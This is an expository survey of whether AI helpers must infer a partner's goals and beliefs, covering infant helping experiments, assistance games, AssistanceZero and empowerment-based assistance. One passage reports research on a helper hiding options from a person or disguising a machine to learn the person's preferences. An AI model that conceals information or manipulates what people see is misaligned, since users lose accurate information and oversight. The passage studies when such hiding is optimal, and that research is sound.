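# Whether AI agents must model a partner's goals and hidden information in order to help

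## What counts as helping, and what can a helper know about its partner?

An artificial agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Many such agents work with a partner, such as a household robot with its owner, a game-playing program with a human teammate, or one language model with another. The agent can try to work out what its partner wants, believes and privately knows, and act on the answer. It can also help without knowing any of this, as people do when they hold a door for whoever is behind them. Researchers in game theory, reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) and developmental psychology study how much an agent has to find out about another before it can help. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to an agent in order to predict or explain what it does.

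### Helping, meaning to help, and cooperating for gain

The helper is the agent that gives help, and the partner is the agent it is meant to help succeed. A helper helps if its partner can expect to do better with it than with a helper that does nothing. Because this definition depends on expected rather than actual results, a sensible attempt that fails through bad luck still counts as help, and a blunder that happens to turn out well does not.

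This definition covers only the effect of an action, whereas psychologists usually include its aim too. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, treat helping as an action whose goal is to make another agent's action less effortful or more rewarding, so that the helper's success consists in the partner's. Their experiments with three-year-olds give a good reason to distinguish aim from effect. When the children had to clear one of two obstacles for a character who was collecting objects, they did not reliably choose the one whose removal would save the character the most effort. Yet when they watched two other characters, they correctly pointed out which one had helped. Evidently a child can understand what helping is, and presumably intend to help, but still help less than they could have.

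An agent can also help for its own gain. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) consider a language model that gives up some credits so that another model earns more. The first model may value the other's success for its own sake, expect repayment, or think that the other will spend the credits on goals they share. An observer can't tell these motives apart from a single choice, so Perrault and Wilder propose varying the circumstances. If the other model will never learn of the decision, the hope of repayment no longer gives the first model a reason to help. If the other is a copy whose reward is opposed to the agent's own, an agent that cares about its group should keep cooperating, while one that cooperated because copies share its goals should stop. All these agents help by the effect-based definition, but they will stop helping under different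 conditions.

### Team games and mixed-motive games

Some notation makes the definition exact. The world is in a state $s$. Each agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, which may reveal only part of the state, and picks an action $a_i$. The state and the actions together fix the next state, perhaps with some chance involved, and they give each agent a reward $r_i$, a number that scores how well things are going for that agent. A policy $\pi_i$ is the rule by which agent $i$ chooses actions from what it has observed. Write $J_P(\pi_H, \pi_P)$ for the total reward that the partner can expect when helper and partner follow the policies $\pi_H$ and $\pi_P$, and $\pi_0$ for the policy of doing nothing. The amount of help is then

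$$J_P(\pi_H, \pi_P) - J_P(\pi_0, \pi_P).$$

If the number is negative, the helper is hindering its partner. The formula leaves two things to judgement. Doing nothing can itself affect the partner, since a robot that stands still in a narrow kitchen blocks the door. The formula also uses the same partner policy in both terms, although a partner who knows it has a helper may well start to point, wait or ask.

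In a team game all agents receive the same reward, so whatever raises the partner's expected reward also raises the helper's. Assistance games, in which a human and a helper share a reward function whose parameters only the human knows, are team games. In a mixed-motive game the rewards partly agree and partly conflict, as they do for two drivers who both want to avoid a crash and both want to go first. Helping can then lower the helper's own reward, and the partner may have reason to hide what it wants.

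### Five things a helper might know

Either kind of game can contain private information, meaning anything relevant that one agent knows and the other cannot observe. Suppose a clerk at a railway station has a traveller as his partner. There are at least five things he might know about her, and he can know any one of them without knowing the rest.

| What the clerk knows | What it is | How he could know this and nothing else |
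|---|---|---|
| Her goal | The outcome or reward function that her actions serve | She phones ahead to say that she wants to get to Lyon |
| Her belief | What she takes to be true, rightly or wrongly | He overhears her say that "the train" goes from platform 4 |
| Her private observation | What she has seen or heard and he has not | A colleague tells him which notice she has just read round the corner, but not what she made of it |
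| Her ability | What she is able to do | She is on crutches and cannot take the stairs |
| Her policy | How she acts, given what she observes | She goes through the left-hand gate every morning, and he has no idea why |

The five are separate, but each is evidence about the others. When the clerk sees the traveller hurry towards platform 4, he can guess her destination only if he also knows which train she thinks is there. If he knows that she habitually uses the left-hand gate, he can predict that she will use it again without understanding why. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, sets a stricter standard, under which a machine with a theory of mind should be able to explain why people act as they do as well as predict what they will do next. By that standard, a clerk who knows only the traveller's habit has no theory of her mind.

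### The infant helping experiment

The best-known test of whether helpers use a partner's belief comes from *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009). A man showed each child a toy caterpillar and put it into one of two boxes. For half the children, he then left the room to fetch his keys. While he was away, a woman moved the toy to the other box as a "trick" on him and locked both boxes with wooden pins. For the other half, he stayed and watched her move it. In both cases he then went to the box where he had put the toy, now empty, tugged at the lid without opening it, and sat back looking puzzled. The child had learned how the pins worked and could open either box.

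Among the 18-month-olds, 72% went to the box with the toy when the man had not seen it moved. When he had seen it moved, 84% went to the empty box he had just tried. The 16-month-olds also behaved differently in the two conditions, but when the man had seen the move, they split almost evenly between the boxes. The figures for the 18-month-olds exclude 18 who did not help at all and 10 who helped only with a parent's assistance.

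Buttelmann and colleagues argue that the children must have used the man's belief, because the right way to help him as he pulls at the lid depends on what he believes. If he thinks his toy is in the box, he is pulling because he wants the toy, but if he knows the toy is elsewhere, he must want the box open for some other reason.

The child can use the man's belief as evidence about his goal. Suppose that the child can open only one box, and that the man wants either the toy or the box he tried. If $p$ is the probability that he wants the toy, fetching it succeeds with probability $p$ and opening the box he tried succeeds with probability $1-p$, so the child should fetch the toy whenever $p$ is above one half. What the man saw matters only because it shifts $p$. If he had said "I want my caterpillar", his mistake about where it was would not have changed what the child should do.

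#### The replications

In 2018 the journal *Cognitive Development* devoted a special issue to repeats of this and similar experiments. In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues describe the independent attempts at the helping task as partial replications or null results. The clearest failure came from two of these researchers, who ran the task at a table. In the false-belief condition, 37% of the infants chose the toy's box, and 58% did so in a second experiment with the boxes slightly further away. Neither figure was above chance. Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate, who criticize these replications in *Invited Commentary*, count more than 30 published reports of early false-belief understanding and attribute this failure to boxes so close that infants grabbed at them on impulse. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues reply that few infants touched both boxes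 at once, as impulsive infants might, and that the reported successes come from a handful of laboratories.

Another attempt did find half of the effect. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, ran only the condition in which the adult misses the move, and 59 of 94 infants went to the toy, which is above chance. But without a comparison group, the study cannot rule out that infants go for the toy whatever the adult knows.

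Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues ran both conditions with somewhat older children, 20 to 32 months, in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*. Nearly all the children fetched the toy for an adult who had missed the move, and more than half also fetched it when she had seen the move. The difference was borderline at best.

| Children who went to the box with the toy | Adult missed the move | Adult saw the move |
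|---|---|---|
| Buttelmann and colleagues, 2½ years | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Buttelmann and colleagues, 18 months | 18 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Buttelmann and colleagues, 16 months | 20 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Powell and colleagues, 17–20 months | 59 of 94 | not run |
| Priewasser and colleagues, two boxes | 13 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Priewasser and colleagues, adult tries a third box | 18 of 26 | 8 of 27 |

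(For Priewasser and colleagues the counts include a few children who first opened the box that the adult had tried, to show her that it was empty, and then went straight to the toy.)

#### Belief, ignorance or the situation

The last row of the table reports a test of a rival explanation. Priewasser and colleagues noticed that the two conditions differ in more than what the adult believes. In one, the adult leaves in the middle of a game with her toy and someone then hides it with a giggle, so she will plainly want it back. In the other, she watches without protest while somebody else moves it, so she seems to have lost interest. A child could respond to this difference without considering beliefs. The researchers call this teleology: the child sees what outcome would be good and which facts stand in its way, and acts on those. For example, anybody can see that a birthday cake should be under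 a roof when it starts to rain, without asking who believes what.

Priewasser and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding a third box, which had never held the toy, and having the adult tug at it. She knows that she did not put the toy there. Children who reason from her belief should therefore conclude that she wants something else and help her open the box, whereas children who assume that she wants her toy should fetch it. Eighteen of the 26 children fetched it. The researchers report Bayes factors, which measure how much better a hypothesis predicts the data than the assumption that children have no preference. The Bayes factor was about 18 for their own account, that children assume she wants her toy, and 0.00076 for the belief account, which means that "no preference" predicted the choices more than a thousand times better than the belief account did.

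That is strong evidence against one inference, but the design has weaknesses. When the adult tried the original box with a third one present, the difference between conditions was no longer significant, partly because children tended to go to whichever box was in the middle. Baillargeon and colleagues also objected that nobody had drawn the children's attention to the third box, so it is unclear what the children thought the adult believed was in it.

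Powell and colleagues also raise an intermediate explanation for the original task. Infants may register that the adult does not know where the toy is without attributing any particular false belief to her. The three-box test does not rule this out, because someone who has lost track of a toy might look anywhere, including a third box. A study across many laboratories casts some doubt on it. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) found that the anticipatory glances of adults, but not those of 521 toddlers, distinguished an agent who knew from one who did not. However, the study measured glances rather than helping, and the toddlers may have had the ability without showing it.

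All of these explanations still involve the adult's goal, and Priewasser and colleagues explicitly say that the children must know it. The dispute is over whether the children work it out by considering her beliefs.

### Three meanings of "must model"

A partner model is information inside an agent that varies with some property of its partner. The model is explicit if a component is designed to represent the partner, such as a list of possible goals whose probabilities the program updates after each of the partner's moves. It is implicit if the information arises in a general-purpose memory through training, as it does in some agents. An agent with no partner model can still help. For example, a robot that unlocks every box it finds would have been of some use to the man with the caterpillar.

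So "a helper must model its partner" can mean at least three things.

1. *The best help depends on a fact about the partner.* This is a claim about the game, and one can check it without examining any helper: change the fact and see whether the best policy changes. In the box experiment it does, as long as the child may open only one box.
2. *The helper's behaviour must track that fact.* This does not follow from dependence alone. The helper may have no way to learn the fact, or a compromise may do nearly as well. Behaviour can also track a fact by way of a stand-in. In the original experiment the woman giggled only when the man was out of the room, so a child who reacted to the giggle would have fetched the toy at the right times without a thought about his beliefs.
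3. *The helper must contain an explicit model of that fact.* Behaviour alone is poor evidence for this. Infants who fetch the toy at the right times may represent a false belief, or mere ignorance, or only a toy that somebody will want back, and nearly a decade of watching which box they open had not settled which. With an artificial agent a researcher has another option, which is to look inside it, or to build one helper with the component and one without and compare how their partners fare.

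## When does the best help depend on the partner's goal?

Suppose a partner is walking down a cluttered corridor towards two doors. It wants door A with probability 0.7 and door B with probability 0.3, and the helper has time for one action. Opening the right door is worth +1. Opening the wrong one is worth $-c$, because it gets in the partner's way. Clearing the corridor is worth 0.3 whichever door the partner wants.

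| Helper's action | Partner wants A | Partner wants B | Average if $c=1$ | Average if $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door A | +1 | $-c$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Open door B | $-c$ | +1 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Clear the corridor | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With $c=1$, a helper that doesn't know the goal should guess A, which earns 0.4 on average. A helper that knows the goal always opens the right door and gets 1, so knowing the goal is worth 0.6. With $c=2$, guessing A earns only 0.1 on average, so the uninformed helper should clear the corridor instead, which earns 0.3. Knowing the goal is then worth $1-0.3=0.7$.

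These differences are the value of information: how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns a fact before acting. If $U(a,g)$ is the worth of action $a$ when the partner's goal is $g$, the value of learning the goal is

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\max_a U(a,g)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_g\big[U(a,g)\big].$$

The helper can choose a different action for each goal in the first term, but must choose one action for all goals in the second. The difference can't be negative, because a helper that learns the goal can still take the action it would have taken without knowing it. The difference is zero exactly when a single action is best under every goal the partner might have. For example, if clearing the corridor were worth 1, knowing the goal would be worth nothing, even though the helper would be just as unsure of it.

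The partner's goal matters when different goals call for different help, and how much it matters depends on the alternatives. If clearing the corridor were worth 0.9, the best help would still depend on the goal, but a helper that ignored the goal would lose only 0.1. Judging by behaviour can mislead when $c=2$, because the best uninformed helper does the same thing whatever the partner wants, even though knowing the goal is worth more in that case.

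### Inferring a goal from actions

A helper that can watch its partner for a moment need not choose between knowing the goal and guessing it. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, set this up as a hidden-goal decision problem. At the start of each episode chance draws a goal, which the partner knows and the helper does not. The two then take turns acting, and the helper sees the state of the world and everything the partner does. Since the goal stays fixed, each action of the partner is further evidence about the same hidden fact. When the partner takes action $a$ in state $s$, the helper revises the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule:

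$$P_{\text{new}}(g)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{old}}(g)\,\pi_P(a\mid s,g),$$

where $\pi_P(a\mid s,g)$ is the probability that a partner with goal $g$ would act this way, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the partner in the corridor steps towards the door it wants 80% of the time. A step towards A raises the probability that it wants A from 0.7 to 0.90, and the helper should open A. A step towards B lowers that probability to 0.37. With $c=1$, the helper is then too uncertain to open either door and should clear the corridor. On average, a helper that watches one step gets 0.61 instead of 0.4, which is about a third of the gain from being told the goal.

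The 80% is an assumption about how the partner's goal affects its actions. If the partner wanders at random before choosing a door, a step towards A is no evidence about its goal, and the probability of A stays at 0.7. If the partner has the doors mixed up and walks towards the wrong one 80% of the time, the same step lowers the probability of A to 0.37. The same observation can therefore raise the probability of a goal, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the helper thinks the partner's actions reflect what it wants. More data of the same kind does not solve this problem, because a partner who wants A and a confused partner who wants B can behave identically however long the helper watches.

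The usual assumption is that the partner is roughly rational. Fern and colleagues start from

$$\pi_P(a\mid s,g)\propto \exp\big(K\,Q(a,s,g)\big),$$

where $Q(a,s,g)$ measures how well the partner can expect to do if it takes action $a$ and then pursues $g$ as well as it can alone. The larger $K$ is, the more reliably the partner picks its best action. Their helper treats this rule as a first guess and corrects it as it sees what a particular person really does. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) goes a step further and treats the partner's biases as hidden too, so that the helper has to infer both what its partner wants and how its partner tends to go wrong.

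Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best help in a hidden-goal problem is, in general, PSPACE-complete (at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory), even when actions have no random effects. But they also found that a simple rule does well in a large class of problems, where wrong help carries no penalty and the partner accepts any help that suits its goal. The helper considers the goals still possible and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probability. If the partner turns it down and does something else, the remaining goals are those that fit what the partner did but not what the helper offered. Together these have at most half the remaining probability, since otherwise the helper would have made a different offer. Each mistake therefore at least halves the remaining probability, so with 1,024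 equally likely goals the helper can make at most ten mistakes.

They tried this kind of helper on 12 graduate students in a grid of rooms, where each student had to fetch wood, food or gold and the helper could open one door before each move. A wrong door cost no more than doing nothing, which corresponds to $c=0$ in the corridor. The two versions of the helper cut the students' actions by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and a helper that knew the goal 78%. (It could not save everything, because the student always opened the first door.)

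### Acting while several goals are possible

Pursuing the most likely goal is often the wrong way for a helper to act on its probabilities, as the corridor with $c=2$ illustrates. Fern and colleagues' helper scores each action under every goal and averages the scores, weighted by probability. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with a helper that draws one goal at random from its current probabilities and acts as if that goal were certain. In a game where players use keys to reach gems behind locked doors, the quickest way to the most likely gem sometimes put another one out of reach. The averaging helper kept both within reach. However, it failed in the one problem where its probabilities were badly off, while the randomizing helper sometimes got that problem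 right by luck.

The version of averaging that Fern and colleagues used also scores each action as though all doubt about the goal will vanish after the next step, so it assigns no value to actions that only gather information, such as asking a question. They expected this to matter little where people reveal their goals quickly. In simulations of the rooms, looking a few steps further ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62% at best, and took over 80 times as long per action.

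The household helper in *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) looks for actions that would be useful for many of its partner's possible goals. It works in a simulated apartment, where its partner might be laying a table, filling a dishwasher or stocking a fridge. A neural network proposes 20 possible goals. For each one, the program plans what a partner with that goal would do next, and it drops the goal if the partner does something that is not in the plan. It then searches the planned steps as well as the final goals for something useful to do. A candidate scores higher if a larger share of the surviving goals include it and if it would save more time, and lower if it would take more effort or cause more disturbance.

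This lets NOPA give sensible help when it has only partly inferred the partner's goal. After the partner picks up two forks, for example, NOPA may infer that the partner probably also needs two plates, but not whether they belong on the kitchen table or the coffee table. It then fetches the plates and hands them to the partner. If NOPA picks up an object that turns out not to be needed, it puts the object back.

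NOPA sped up the tasks more than any other helper that was not told the goal, including one that always pursued the most likely goal. A baseline based on work on empowerment did whatever was most often useful across randomly drawn goals, and it helped little. A helper that knew the goal reached a speedup of 1.29, where 1 means that help halves the number of steps. When ten people played the partner, NOPA still did better than helpers that pursued the most likely goal or a random one.

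### Partners who want to be understood

In the hidden-goal problem the partner is part of the scenery. It acts by a fixed rule and never does anything for the sake of being understood. People do, of course: they point, exaggerate and demonstrate. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the partner a second decision-maker. The result is the standard assistance game, with a shared reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ whose parameter $\theta$ is the human's secret. Nobody has to program the human to teach or the robot to learn, since both raise the reward they share. (Plain inverse reinforcement learning, from which the name comes, infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert who acts as if nobody were watching.)

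One of their examples shows why an efficient demonstration can be a poor lesson. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.52$, a slight preference for paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that assumes it is watching such a person concludes only that $\theta$ is above one half, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are worth the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on their own two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

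Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, even when both players adapt to each other, the best pair of policies need not rely on the helper modeling the human's model of the helper, and so on. There is always an optimal pair in which both players' actions depend only on the current state, the robot's probabilities for $\theta$ and, for the human, $\theta$ itself. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see and gives the human a rule of the form "if your $\theta$ is this, do that". Because $\theta$ is the only private information in the game, the coordinator faces an ordinary decision problem with one hidden variable. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve this problem and dropped the requirement that the human be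 rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the simulated human still taught the robot, and the robot performed better as a result.

#### One round of reading between the lines

The problem is that the robot must know it is being taught. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which an action means one thing to a helper that takes it literally and another to a helper that takes it as a hint. A partner and a helper are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the partner places one more before the helper places the last. The wide shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

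A literal helper assumes that the partner builds as if alone and picks evenly among equally good moves. A partner who wants the wide shape must then place its block at the side, while one who wants the tall shape does so half the time. If the helper gave the wide shape probability $b$ beforehand, seeing a block go to the side raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

When $b$ is below one third, the result is still below one half, so the helper puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the partner places its block on top instead, the helper fills in the side, which also completes the tall shape. A partner who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it, however rational the helper believes the partner to be.

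A pragmatic helper reasons one round further by imagining a partner who foresees how a literal helper would react and allows for occasional mistakes. If that partner wanted the tall shape, it would place its block on top, since this leaves no doubt about the goal and makes a mistake less likely. The helper therefore infers from a block at the side that the partner wants the wide shape. As the assumed rationality of the partner grows, the probability the helper assigns to the wide shape approaches 1, whatever probability it started with.

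Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round yields the best possible play whenever each goal has its own signalling actions and the partner loses nothing by using them. Finding the signals then takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal. They demonstrate this only in the block game with simulated players and leave out cases where one action is the best signal for several goals.

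The method also depends heavily on the partner giving hints. Suppose $b=0.2$ and the partner builds as if alone. The literal helper always completes the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic helper takes every block at the side as a hint, so it misreads the half of tall builders who put a block there without meaning anything by it, and is right only 60% of the time. With a partner who does give hints, the pragmatic helper is right every time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac see an advantage even when the model is inaccurate, because a pragmatic helper responds more to what its partner does and the partner can therefore steer it. That seems right only if the partner finds out how the helper reads its moves.

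### Using a belief without storing it

According to the theorem, optimal play needs only the state and a belief about the goal. This identifies which part of the past is relevant, but it does not imply that a helper has to represent that belief explicitly.

The helper in the corridor could follow two instructions: open A if the partner steps towards A, and clear the corridor if it steps towards B. With $c=1$ and a partner that heads the right way 80% of the time, no helper that sees the same single step can do better. These instructions don't mention probabilities or goals. The helper's belief is a function of what it has observed, and the best action is a function of that belief, so a helper can go directly from observations to actions without computing the belief. It also needs less information than the belief contains. For $c=1$ the helper should open A when A's probability is above 0.65,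 open B when it is below 0.35, and otherwise clear the corridor, so it never has to distinguish 0.7 from 0.9.

The shortcut is less flexible. If door B becomes the more popular one, a helper that computes its belief can use the new prior, while the two instructions are out of date. Somebody also has to find the instructions, by calculation or by trial and error. That is trivial with two doors and one step, but it may be the whole difficulty with a realistic number of goals and a long history.

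### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extended assistance games from toy problems to a more realistic size. Earlier work had used fewer than 20 possible goals, and this paper used about $10^{400}$. The task is to build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid with ten types of block (counting air). The partner can see a blueprint of the house and the helper cannot. Both players get +1 for each block that either correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake. Each block therefore repeats the corridor problem with $c=1$, so a helper that looks no further than the next block should place it only if it is more likely right than wrong. Some help, such as digging out the foundation, needs hardly any knowledge of the house, while the final decorations need a great deal.

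Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a helper to map observations directly to actions, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The helper easily built a house when it could see the blueprint, but learned to do almost nothing when the blueprint was hidden. They think this happens because nearly every block the helper places early in training is wrong, so it learns to stop placing them.

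AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Such a search needs to know what each move leads to and what it is worth, and here both depend on the hidden house. The network therefore takes the history of the game as input and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the helper might take;
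- an estimate of the reward still to come;
- a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the partner might take next.

To choose an action, the program simulates many continuations of the game. In each one it picks a promising action for the helper, draws a likely reply from the partner and scores the result by its average reward over the predicted houses:

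$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_{\theta} R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h'),$$

where $h'$ is the history including the new actions. This is the same averaging over goals as in the corridor. After each batch of games, training moves the first output towards the actions that the search preferred and the second towards the rewards that followed. It moves the other two towards the real blueprint and the partner's real actions, both of which are available during training. A further term keeps the predicted houses from drifting towards whichever ones came up most recently.

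The helper's predictions are only as good as the simulated partner it trains with, and assuming a near-rational partner worked poorly in this case. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building 18 houses, half of them with a human assistant. Simulated partners trained purely to maximize reward predicted these people's actions poorly and built too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Partners trained to imitate the recordings predicted well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. A partner that combined imitation with searching ahead for reward worked best, matching people in both its actions and its building speed.

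The table gives results on houses the helper had not seen in training. The upper rows use a partner that only imitates people, and the lower rows use one that also searches ahead.

| Helper | House completed | Partner's building actions | Share built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Imitating partner* | | | |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
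| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |
| *Imitating partner that searches ahead* | | | |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the partner's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to copy a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The two weak helpers in the lower half represent common ways of training AI assistants. One, like a code-completion tool, does what it expects the user to do next. The other is also fine-tuned on examples, as chatbots are. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard to judge which of two single moves in a long building job is more helpful.

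Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the fine-tuned helper, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The order varied, and they weren't told which helper was which. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They were especially impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the row.

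AssistanceZero does much better than PPO, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from its explicit model of the partner's goal, because it also has search and a prediction of the partner's actions, which PPO lacks. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and let the trained network pick its actions directly, it did just as well, so the helper does not need to consult its predictions about the house during play. It may still use the same information, since all four outputs come from one network that had to learn to keep track of the house during training. Predicting the goal is also not enough by itself, since adding a goal-prediction target to the best version of PPO reduced the helper's share of the house from 7.2% to 2.8%. The explicit goal model seems to have helped mainly during training, when the search used it to plan.

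### When the helper has private information too

In the cases so far, only the partner has had hidden information. Real helpers often know things their partners don't, and the best help may then be to share them. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistance games in which each side may see only part of the world. They ask whether a helper that shares its partner's goals would ever have reason to keep the partner from seeing something.

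Hiding information can help a person, although it seems it should not, because in a decision by a single agent the value of information is never negative. For example, a person may want to install a piece of software and call up a list of the available versions, only some of which work with the rest of the system. The helper knows which ones work, but it can only hide entries from the list. Its best policy is to hide the versions that don't work. The person can then pick any version from the list and be right, without knowing that there is a helper.

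Each act of hiding, taken alone, leaves the person with less information than the full list would, but the policy as a whole does not. Someone who knows that the helper hides exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the short list which ones are compatible, which the full list would not have shown. Emmons and colleagues prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the helper's policy, taken as a whole, withholds nothing. They also prove that single acts of hiding are unnecessary if the helper has no private information or can send the partner messages freely. The researchers expect some hiding to remain useful in practice, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

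A helper may also hide information to learn the person's goal. In another of the paper's examples, a person chooses between two computers on a shared cluster. The person cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the processor's brand. If both machines are ordinary, the choice reveals only the brand preference. A helper that will later pick machines for the person can do better by making one of the two look like a graphics machine and seeing which the person takes. The person could in principle use the choice between two ordinary machines to signal the preference that matters, but only if both sides had agreed on a code beforehand. If the person can simply tell the helper what they want, the helper no longer has this reason to disguise a machine.

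When the partner also knows something useful, hiding options wastes some of that knowledge. Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products, each with two qualities that count equally. The person sees one quality of each product. The helper sees the other quality of some products and can help only by hiding products. When the helper had no private information, each product it hid made the result worse on average. The more the helper knew, the more products it was best to hide, until hiding another wasted too much of what the person knew. Hiding all but one, which amounts to making the choice for the person, was best only when the person chose almost at random.

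## Can an agent help without inferring the goal?

In the earlier example, clearing the corridor helped the partner equally whichever door it wanted. Several research groups have tried to turn this kind of help into a general rule that an agent should increase what its partner can do and let the partner decide what to do. Such a rule needs a measure of what the partner can do that does not depend on what it wants. The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005.

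### Measuring influence

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence the future states of its world. It builds on mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average. If $A$ is the partner's action and $S'$ is a later state, then

$$I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A).$$

Here $H(S')$ is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and $H(S'\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, $I(A;S')$, is large when many states might follow and the action largely determines which one does. Empowerment is the highest value of $I(A;S')$ over all ways of choosing actions. If actions have no random effects, it is $\log_2$ of the number of states the partner can bring about.

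Suppose the partner in the corridor can head for door A, head for door B or stay where it is. If crates block the whole corridor, all three actions leave it in the same place, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1=0$ bits. If crates block only the way to B, two outcomes are possible and its empowerment is 1 bit. If the corridor is clear, its empowerment is $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits. A helper that maximizes the partner's empowerment therefore clears the whole corridor, even if the partner has no interest in door B.

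### Moving blocks and opening doors

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built a helper on this idea in *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment). They add the partner's empowerment to the helper's other rewards, such as a reward for avoiding collisions. In their main simulation, the partner is on a grid, surrounded by blocks that are too heavy for it but that the helper can move. The program estimates empowerment by playing out 1,000 random continuations and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The table compares this helper with helpers that infer the goal and one that is told the goal.

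| Helper | Partner starts in a corner | Partner starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

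(The percentages are success rates. The steps are averages over successful trials only, which flatters the helpers that often failed.)

The empowerment helper always succeeded but was slower than a helper that knew the goal. Its partner needed 28% more steps from the corner and two and a half times as many from the centre. The difference is probably larger in the centre because there are four blocks to choose from, and a helper that knows the goal knows which one to move first.

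Goal inference sometimes failed because the helper put a block on top of the real goal. The partner then walked up to the block and waited, which gave the helper no further evidence about the partner's goal, and both stood there until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. An empowerment helper would have moved the block, because a partner next to a block can do less. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods. For a user study with the video game Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft with thrusters, they replaced empowerment with the variance of the end states, which takes less computation. The helper learned to stabilize the craft, and people landed it successfully more often.

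#### Widening the partner's choices

To estimate empowerment this way, a helper needs a simulator where it can try out the partner's actions. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. Their helper maximizes the partner's "choice", which they measure in three ways: the number of states the partner might reach within $n$ steps, the entropy of its state after $n$ steps, or the entropy of its next action, which takes the least computation. They base this on earlier proofs that, for most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep options open when all else is equal. Most partners should therefore benefit from having more options, although a particular partner may not.

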